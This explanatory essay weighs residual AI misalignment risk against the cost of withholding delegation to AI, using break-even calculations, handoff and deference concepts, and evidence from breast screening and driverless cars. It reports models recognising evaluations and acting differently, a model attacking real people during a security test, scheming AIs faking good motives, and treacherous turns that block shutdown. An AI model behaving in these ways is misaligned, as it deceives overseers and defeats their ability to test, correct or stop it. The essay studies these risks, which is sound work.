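# Residual AI misalignment risk and the cost of withholding delegation

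## What it means to delegate to an AI that may be misaligned

An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that the people responsible for it would reject. Developers train and test their systems to prevent this, but no current method rules it out, so any system they deploy has some chance of being misaligned. This becomes a practical problem once an AI can make important decisions better than people can, because letting it decide could save many lives but could also end in disaster if it is misaligned. Economics, moral philosophy and AI safety research all bear on how large a risk of this kind is worth accepting and who has the right to accept it.

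Suppose a national drug regulator could delegate its approval decisions to an AI that reads trial data faster and more accurately than the regulator's reviewers. Delegating would get effective drugs to patients sooner and let fewer dangerous ones through. But an AI with hidden aims could approve a harmful drug that millions of people then take, and the reviewers who might have noticed would no longer be checking. If the regulator refuses to delegate, it keeps those reviewers, but patients continue to die of diseases that drugs approved sooner would have treated.

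The stakes rise when an AI company lets its AI direct the training of its successors. The company gains faster research, including on safety, but risks a misaligned system passing its aims on to later, more capable ones. Companies have already moved some way towards this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

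### The terms of the comparison

Delegation means letting an AI make and carry out decisions without a person effectively checking each one. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has delegated, because the signature is not an effective check. Withholding delegation means refusing, limiting or delaying this, but it still allows heavy use of AI. A regulator whose reviewers read an AI's analysis and then work through the trial data themselves is withholding delegation.

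The residual misalignment probability is the chance, after all available training and testing, that the AI has motives its overseers would reject. It differs from the probability of catastrophe, because a misaligned AI may be too weak to do great harm, or people may catch it in time. Roughly:

probability of catastrophe from misalignment = residual misalignment probability × probability that a misaligned AI, once people delegate to it, causes a catastrophe

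As a hypothetical example, if a drug-approval AI had a 5% chance of having bad motives, and those motives had a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be 1 in 2,000. For an AI that trains its successors, the same 5% chance of bad motives could mean a risk of nearly 5%.

The worst outcome considered here is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A lasting AI takeover that left people alive but powerless would count. The risk of such an outcome is compared with background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe that continues while people withhold delegation. Background risk includes the danger to a patient from an untreated disease, and the danger to humanity from pandemics, nuclear war and AI systems built by less careful developers.

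Expected value combines the possible benefits and harms of delegating into one number by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose delegation would save 10,000 lives if the AI's motives are good and lose 50,000 if they are bad. With a 10% chance of bad motives, the expected result is 9,000 lives saved minus 5,000 lost, a gain of 4,000. With a 20% chance, it is 8,000 minus 10,000, a loss of 2,000. The break-even risk, at which delegating and withholding have equal expected value, is between 10% and 20%.

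The sum also depends on whose lives it counts. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On that view, the harm of human extinction is about equal to the loss to the roughly eight billion people now alive. The impersonal view also counts the good in lives that will exist only if humanity survives, and there could be vastly more of those. The choice of view can reverse the conclusion, because a delay in curing disease mostly harms people alive today, while extinction also prevents all later lives.

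### Using an AI, trusting it and letting it decide

People can depend on an AI's goodwill long before they let it decide anything. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calls this a trust-handoff, meaning that the AI could seriously harm people if it chose to and they rely on it not to. In a decision-handoff, the AI makes the decisions, either formally or because humans go along with its choices.

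The draft's small examples come from programming. A programmer who lets Claude write most of a codebase has delegated trust, since Claude could insert security holes that the programmer would miss. If the programmer also accepts nearly every design suggestion by pressing a key, they have delegated decisions too. Trust and decisions tend to be delegated together in a hospital, where an AI that manages patients' care because it outperforms the doctors could also kill those patients.

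At the largest scale, humanity can come to depend on an AI's alignment months before it hands over decisions. By September 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 help run their own network security and are assigned to design their successor. Agent-4 still obeys the executives' orders, but if it is misaligned, humanity has already passed the point of no return. Decision-handoff comes in another branch of the story, in July 2028, when a human committee still has legal authority over a group of superintelligent systems but has learned that objecting only wastes time. The AI Futures Project compares this to a child king whose word is law but whose grand vizier is the person to study to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

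The drug regulator could hand off trust without noticing. If its reviewers keep the final vote but see the trial data only through summaries that the AI writes, the AI can steer their votes. One commenter on the draft suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a similar case, a president who bases every decision on an AI's briefings.

An AI could be safe to trust but unwise to put in charge, so trusting it and letting it decide require different assurances. The AI Futures Project compares this to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest, obey every instruction and leave when dismissed, but still be the wrong choice because their values or appetite for risk would lead the charity in a direction the board does not want.

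Another commenter found the whole distinction unclear, since a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and nobody describes the shareholders as having "handed off trust" to them. This critic would rather ask how much oversight exists, and whether one AI or many competing ones hold power. This is a good objection to treating handoff as a single dated event, and the draft itself concedes that both kinds are matters of degree. It is a weaker objection to the underlying point that human approval of each decision does not show that the AI behind it is unable to do harm.

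Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, treats deference to AI as a matter of degree. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines deferring as having AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Deference is full when people use and trust the AI for everything and could not contain it if it turned out to be badly misaligned. It is partial when some weak control remains, or when people defer in certain areas that are hard to check and do the work themselves in others. People can also defer task by task. For example, a drug regulator might let an AI approve generic copies of existing medicines but have its own reviewers assess new compounds.

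Redwood expects pressure towards full deference because refusing to defer becomes less competitive as AIs improve, and because control stops working once they are capable enough. It hopes that the first AIs to receive this trust need not be perfect, because AIs that are aligned and wise enough will make their successors more so. Redwood calls this self-correcting condition the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, it tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks successfully above 90%. That figure is conditional, since the essay mostly assumes that the first AIs are not schemers, meaning systems that fake good motives while pursuing other goals. It therefore leaves out a large part of the residual misalignment probability.

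People disagree about whether to hand off trust to AIs that may still be scheming. In comments on the AI Futures Project's draft, the Redwood essay's author argued that doing so could plausibly be right if the alternatives were worse. The reply granted that they might be, but urged people not to treat trusting untrustworthy AIs as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. The draft's example of a case where the alternatives might be worse is an arms race close to war. The AI Futures Project expects those in charge to hand off trust too early and decisions too late, so the world would carry the risk of takeover without getting much of the benefit.

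### Why the residual probability is hard to measure

Good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence that an AI shares its overseers' aims. An AI with other aims would also behave well if it had worked out that bad behaviour would lead to retraining or shutdown.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned AI can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and a well-aligned system would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 3%. If a misaligned system can recognise the test and would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%. More tests of the same sort add little, since a system that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

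Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models before release, reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, and Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring action. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, and a judge scored whether this shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing on the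 direction or size of the change in behaviour.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also accompany worse behaviour, so the direction of the relationship is not obvious. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model questions is therefore not a reliable way to learn how it will act.

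Overseers also can't count on catching in use what they missed in testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let one AI system monitor another in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely" in its models. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the particular training these models received, and the results of their alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. Models' awareness of being tested could weaken two of them at once, by making both the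 record of earlier models and the assessment of the new ones look better than they should. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In the equation above, they were fairly confident that the product was small because the second factor was small, but much less sure of the first. A rating based on limited capability holds only until the models improve. The review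 was also light, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

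### What experts estimate

Without measurements, people often turn to experts' personal estimates, which range from near zero to near one and refer to different events. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's account of that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano's event is broader than Hubinger's, because a takeover need not kill everyone, and its deadline is much nearer.

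*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero, from the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety concepts, which may mean that knowing less makes people worry less, or only that worried people read the literature. The sample is limited, since about one in ten of those invited replied and only around ten respondents were safety researchers.

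Franzen, a technology journalist, gives reasons for scepticism but no numerical estimate. Franzen thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other, well-aligned AIs to help them fight back. Franzen worries more about humans using AI against one another. The step from intelligence to benevolence is the weak one, because Mythos 5 carried out an attack even though it could state that the attack would harm real people.

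All these figures are judgements about AI development as a whole, not measurements of a single system. They cover many companies, many generations of systems and, in some cases, every way in which AI could bring about the disaster. Hubinger's 10%, for example, is about the world over the next ten years. A regulator who used it as the residual misalignment probability of a drug-approval AI could overestimate or underestimate the risk from that system.

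## When an imperfectly aligned AI is still worth using

### The break-even rule

Anyone who can estimate what they stand to gain and lose by delegating can work out how much risk of misalignment to accept. Let B be the gain from delegating if the AI is aligned and L the loss if it is misaligned, both compared with withholding delegation. If p is the residual misalignment probability, the expected value of delegating is:

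(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero whenever p is below the break-even risk, B/(B + L). In the earlier example of an AI that would save 10,000 lives or lose 50,000, the break-even risk is 10,000/60,000, or about 17%. L is an average over everything a misaligned AI might do. If a misaligned AI would cause a loss of 900 one time in ten and otherwise make no difference, L is 90.

If the benefit B is 10 and the loss L is 90, the break-even risk is 10%. An AI with a 5% chance of misalignment is worth using, since the expected gain is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. With B still at 10, the break-even risk falls to 1% when L is 990, 0.1% when L is 9,990, and about 0.001% when L is a million. Once L is much larger than B, making the loss ten times as large cuts the break-even risk to about a tenth. If L has no upper limit, the AI is worth using only if the risk is zero.

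Medicine has used this kind of calculation for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should treat without further tests above the higher threshold, neither test nor treat below the lower one, and test first between them. An AI's overseers can test first too, although a test helps them less if a misaligned AI can recognise it.

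The rule takes B and L as given and treats an AI as either aligned or misaligned. Yet people often delegate to someone whose aims differ a little from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges more than they would like, because the adviser's skill is worth the higher fee.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) attributes the gains and losses from delegating to three properties of the AI. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, value alignment is how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and reach is the set of options open to it.

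They first consider only accuracy, assuming that the person and the AI want the same things. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person thinks them equally likely. The AI gives the first answer 80% when it is true and the second 90% when it is true. On a bet that pays 1 for the right answer and costs 1 for the wrong one, the person expects to break even alone but would always win by letting the AI choose. Letting the AI make every decision, on any subject, requires what the researchers call total trust, which means that whenever the person learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the person must then expect at least that amount too.

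The requirement is stricter when the AI's values can differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that delegating every decision is rational only if the person, after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, would rank the options as it does. If the two would still disagree about one pair of options, the person could face a choice between just those two and would lose by delegating it. Delegating every decision therefore requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating one kind of problem does not, because the AI may never get to make the choices they disagree about. It could still be rational to let an AI with odd views on foreign policy approve drugs, as long as those views do not affect its approvals.

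For this narrower delegation, the person needs to come out ahead only on average. Herrmann and colleagues give each decision-maker a score, the expected loss from wrong choices minus the expected gain from right ones, so a lower score is better. The person should delegate when:

AI's score on the problems it would face ≤ person's score on the problems they would face

The two sides may involve different problems, because an AI with greater reach meets situations that the person never would.

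In one example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Leaving it shut is worth 0 and opening it is worth 2 on average, so Alice always opens it. Bob can first rule out one value that the box does not contain. If he shared Alice's aims, he would leave the box shut whenever −5 and 3 were the values left, and would get her 2.33 on average.

But Bob is biased. Half the time he values opening the box 4 more than Alice does, and half the time 3 less. When he is too eager, he opens every box, just as Alice would, and earns her 2. When he is too reluctant, he opens only after ruling out −5, and earns her 1.83. On average she gets 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should decide for herself.

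If Bob might be unbiased, the break-even rule applies. An unbiased Bob would leave Alice 0.33 better off and a biased one would leave her 0.08 worse off, so she should delegate unless the chance of bias is above 80%. The limit is this high because the bias is mild. A Bob who wanted Alice to lose would open the box only when −5 and 3 were the values left. Her average would then be −0.33, which is 2.33 worse than deciding for herself, and the break-even risk would fall to 12.5%. The tolerable risk of misalignment therefore depends on the kind of misalignment.

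The options an agent has can matter as much as its judgement. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has those three and two better ones. Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90, so she gains by delegating to him for any fee below 1.23. She should delegate even to a hostile Bob if his worst option is better for her than her own best. Having more options can also make delegation worse, since an AI may have harmful ones that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation.

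### Limiting the harm instead of refusing the help

Overseers can often reduce L by limiting what the AI knows or how much it can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a hospital deciding which patient facts to reveal to an AI. The AI either is fully aligned or tries to do as much harm as possible. It reports how likely patients with each attribute are to need a treatment, and the hospital treats those with at least a 50% chance. Each correct treatment adds 1 to the hospital's payoff, and each needless one subtracts 1. The hospital knows from past data how many patients need treatment overall, so the AI's report must match that total.

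Requiring the AI's report to match the known total is a weak safeguard. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the hospital reveals an attribute that 40% of patients have. At best, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. An aligned AI would report this, but a misaligned AI could report that none of them need treatment and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the total in the hospital's records. The hospital would then treat 60% of its patients, none of whom need it.

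The best disclosure reveals attributes that pick out small groups in which the need for treatment may be high, and lumps everyone else together. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept needless treatment of at most 10% of patients. The hospital should then reveal only attributes that single out 10% of patients or fewer. A misaligned AI can get that 10% treated needlessly, but not the other 90%, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 30% do.

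This limits the harm but does not raise the break-even risk. The hospital can gain at most 10% and lose at most 10%, so it breaks even at a 50% risk of misalignment, as it would with a cap of 1%. The cap suits a hospital that cannot tolerate a larger loss. A hospital that cared only about expected value, and thought the risk was below 50%, would do better to reveal everything useful.

In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also show how to improve the odds. The hospital now fixes how many patients are treated, which it can check afterwards, and the AI chooses which ones. The hospital also limits how much the AI's data can reveal. In their example, 4/9 of patients would benefit from treatment. With unrestricted data and 4/9 of patients treated, the hospital gains 4/9 if the AI is aligned and loses 4/9 if it is not, so the break-even risk is again 50%.

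Suppose the hospital instead treats only one patient in six and withholds any data that could identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. An aligned AI can still choose only patients who benefit, for a gain of 1/6. A misaligned AI can no longer pick out the patients treatment is most likely to harm, so at least a third of those it chooses will benefit, and the loss is at most 1/18. The break-even risk rises to 75%.

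Restricting the AI's data works because the restriction is one-sided. When treatment would help only a minority, the AI should get data that can show who will clearly benefit, but not data that can show who will clearly be harmed. When treatment would help most patients, the reverse is best. Fudenberg and Liang find that a cautious hospital should rely on the AI first in groups where about half of patients benefit, because restricting the data gives the most protection there. If treatment helps 4/9 of younger adults, 7/10 of the middle-aged and 1/10 of the oldest, an increasingly cautious hospital would stop using the AI for the oldest patients first and younger adults last.

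The weak point is that the hospital must know how much its data could reveal. The paper assumes the hospital can choose this amount, but an AI useful enough to consult may find patterns the hospital has missed.

People can also make the decision themselves and use the AI only for advice. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies how to use an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. The best policy is to accept moderate advice as given and to treat extreme advice as if it were less extreme. For example, a doctor might accept any reported chance of disease between 20% and 60%, but treat a report of 95% as 60%.

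For a yes-or-no question, advice from an AI that may be misaligned is worthless unless the AI is more likely than not to be aligned. Otherwise, a misaligned AI can give false answers often enough to cancel out the true ones. With ten possible diagnoses, a misaligned AI has to divide its false answers among nine wrong diagnoses, so advice can be useful once the chance of alignment exceeds 10%. Dworczak and Smolin show only that the benefit is above zero, and it may be small. Advice also protects people only if they have enough information of their own to judge it. A drug regulator that sees trial data only through the AI's summaries lacks that information.

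### Losses without a limit

All these safeguards depend on knowing how large the worst-case loss is. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital can lose at most 1 for each patient it treats. A drug regulator could let its AI approve only ten drugs a year, but millions of people might take one of the ten. It is hard to see what quota would be useful for an AI that trains its successors, since a single bad successor could cause the worst case. If L includes human extinction, its size also depends on the weight given to the lives of future generations.

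Whether people can reverse a loss matters as much as its size. Suppose a misaligned AI does 9 units of harm a month. If its overseers take ten months to notice and switch it off, L is 90, and with B = 10 the break-even risk is 10%. If they notice after one month, L is only 9 and the break-even risk is 53%. If they can never switch it off, the total harm keeps growing and the break-even risk approaches zero.

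Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but they accept that this works less well as the stakes rise. It also works badly against an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop people from intervening, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, models the human version, in which people must decide whether to trust someone with unknown motives. That person can earn trust through reliable service and then, in some situations, benefit from exploiting it.

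Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of being misaligned, with B = 10 and L = 90. Delegating is worthwhile because the limit is 10%. After a year of faultless work, the overseers want to expand the AI's role, which would raise B to 100 and L to 9,900 and lower the limit to 1%. If a misaligned AI would also have behaved well all year, the good record is no evidence of alignment, so the chance of misalignment is still 5% and the overseers should not expand the role.

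Raising the stakes gradually is a partial answer. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analysed a repeated game in which one player advises another and found that stakes rise over time when the possible conflict of interest is large. Starting small can expose an AI that misbehaves early, but not one patient enough to wait. Overseers are better protected if they never let the stakes exceed what they can tolerate losing. A misaligned AI waiting for its chance would then keep doing useful work for them.

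Experts disagree about how likely an AI is to wait in this way. Researchers on a US government programme tried to produce a treacherous turn by training simple AI agents in settings that rewarded it. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), none arose naturally, although the team could easily plant the behaviour. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates one route to such deception "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model and how people use it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that many of the theorems meant to prove that AIs will seek power do not show that they would do so catastrophically. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that experts also disagree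 about whether people would notice a misaligned AI before it was in control.

### Many copies and many small decisions

A hospital with a hundred doctors can expect their mistakes to be at least partly independent, but a hundred copies of one AI may all make the same mistake at once. If there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned, there is a 5% chance that every copy is. Having the copies check one another adds little protection, and their agreement can make a shared error look like a reliable answer, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns.

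Using different models helps less than it might seem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's behaviour that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar the rest was across models. If N models each have variance σ² in this remaining behaviour, and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is:

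(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models were more alike, but having the same developer made no significant difference to how alike they were.

In simulated markets, the AI traders at first brought prices closer to true values. When Ross and colleagues gave them all the same misleading commentary, pricing errors in all-AI markets rose to between five and seven times the baseline. These are ordinary errors of judgement, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern would hold in other fields. AIs from different developers might differ more in their hidden motives than in their trading habits, but that would need evidence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)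 cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Correlation changes the expected loss only if failing together changes how much damage each failure does. If it doesn't, a 5% chance that all of 1,000 hospitals fail together has the same expected loss as 50 separate failures. Failing together is usually worse, because patients of a failed hospital can go to another only if it still works. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the widespread use of a single model across critical infrastructure as a systemic risk in its own right.

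Many small delegations can therefore be sensible individually but harmful in combination. Suppose 1,000 public agencies each consider using the same AI, which has a 5% chance of being misaligned. Each agency gains 10 (B) if the AI is aligned and loses 90 (L) if it is misaligned, so each expects to gain 5, and together they expect to gain 5,000. But an AI that runs all 1,000 agencies could do things that no single agency's AI could, such as stopping anyone from switching it off. If that raises the combined loss from 90,000 to a million, the expected result is a loss of 40,500, and the break-even risk for society is about 1% instead of 10%. Agencies that count only their own gains and losses will still choose to delegate.

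## What is lost when delegation is withheld

The break-even rule depends on B, the gain from delegating to an aligned AI. B is easy to overestimate, because people who withhold delegation can still use AI under supervision. Suppose a hospital would save 100 patients a year with no AI, 130 if its doctors used an AI and checked its findings, and 140 if the AI worked alone. By not letting the AI work alone, the hospital would lose 10 more patients a year, not 40, because supervised use would already save the other 30. B is therefore 10.

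Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, with forgoing it while 170,000 people a day go on dying of disease, ageing and other causes. This comparison suits a decision about whether to build such an AI, but it overstates the cost of refusing to let the AI act unchecked, since supervised use would also save some of those people. The cost of refusing would be close to the cost of forgoing superintelligence only if people could not follow the AI's work well enough to check it, because supervised use would then achieve little.

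### Estimating the deaths

A rough estimate of the cost in lives multiplies four numbers:

lives lost to a delay = deaths per year × share that AI could prevent × share of those that only delegation would prevent × years of delay

Only the number of deaths is well established. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date, gives 63 million deaths for 2025 in a population of about 8.2 billion. The difference between these figures is negligible compared with the uncertainty about the two shares.

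Suppose an aligned AI could prevent 20% of the 62 million deaths each year, but could prevent a quarter of those only if people delegated to it. Withholding delegation for a year would then result in 3.1 million preventable deaths (62 million × 20% × 25%). Both percentages are assumptions chosen to show the method.

To set this against the risk of extinction, suppose that a year's delay lowers the probability that the AI kills everyone by some amount d. With 8 billion people alive, the delay saves d × 8 billion lives in expectation. It is worth the cost if d is more than 3.1 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.04 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.95% would be enough. Other assumptions give other thresholds:

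| Deaths AI could prevent | Share of those that need delegation | Lives lost per year of delay | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.6 million | 0.008 points |
| 20% | 25% | 3.1 million | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 50% | 15.5 million | 0.2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 62 million | 0.8 points |

The last row is an upper limit for this way of counting, since no AI could prevent more deaths than occur. Even in that row, a year of delay for further work would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If it lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it would lose more lives than it saved in every row but the first.

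Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold somewhat. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, part of a worldwide study of ill health, puts the years of life lost to all deaths in 2023 at 1.81 billion, or roughly 30 per death. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, so they would lose 320 billion years if humanity went extinct. Under the 20% and 25% assumptions, a year's delay means losing 5% of the 1.81 billion, about 90 million years, and the threshold falls from 0.04 percentage points to 0.03. The true threshold is probably lower, because the disease study measures each death against an ideal lifespan, while Bostrom's 40 years reflects how long people actually live.

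The same study attributes another 990 million lost years of healthy life to non-fatal illness and disability, with low back pain, depression and anxiety as the leading causes. If delegation would prevent 5% of this loss too, the threshold rises back to about 0.04 points.

The loss also depends on the age of the people AI would save. The United Nations projects that more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. Preventing a death at 85 usually adds only a few years, because the patient soon dies of something else. If AI also slowed ageing, it could add far more years, and a calculation based on today's lifespans would badly understate the loss.

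Delaying delegation by a year loses a full year of its eventual benefit, even if the benefit builds up slowly. Suppose delegation would save nobody in its first year, 1 million people in its second, 2 million in its third and 3.1 million in every year after that. Starting a year late would mean no additional deaths in the first year, 1 million in each of the next two and 1.1 million in the fourth, for a total of 3.1 million.

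### Breast screening, where supervision keeps most of the benefit

The share of AI's benefit that depends on delegation varies widely between fields, and it appears to be small in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas.

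In a mammography trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows only that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that an earlier analysis found the AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

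The trial involved a little delegation, because the AI chose which scans got a second reader, but a radiologist still read every scan. Results from routine practice are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. In a German study of about 463,000 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

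Letting AI read mammograms without a radiologist would mainly save radiologists' time, and would probably not find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

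In a country with plenty of radiologists, that saving lowers costs and may shorten waiting lists. Where radiologists are scarce, many women get no screening, and an AI working alone could find cancers that nobody would otherwise look for. Delegation would save more lives there, although a trial in Sweden can't show how many.

### Driverless cars, where delegation provides the benefit

A driverless taxi makes thousands of decisions on each trip without a person checking them. Waymo runs the largest such service with published mileage. Its cars can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations, but nobody supervises the driving as a whole.

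*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety research group. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes that caused injury. Companies must report minor scrapes that ordinary drivers don't, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

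Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver and had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in this result, but it uses crash reports that US regulators require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

Waymo does not yet claim to have reduced deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough to show this. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, or slightly more than one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven all of Waymo's miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

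Keeping a person in charge has worked much less well on the road than in the breast clinic. Many ordinary cars now offer partial automation, which steers and adjusts speed while the driver watches and stays ready to take over, but drivers who only have to watch get bored and stop paying attention. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan cars with automatic emergency braking and a collision warning had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without them. Cars that also had partial automation had even fewer, but the extra reduction was just as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use it, so the researchers suggested that better headlights might explain it.

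These results suggest, but don't prove, that most of the safety benefit of automated driving depends on delegation. Waymo's cars have better sensors and more capable software than the BMWs and Nissans in the older study, so the human supervisor is not the only difference.

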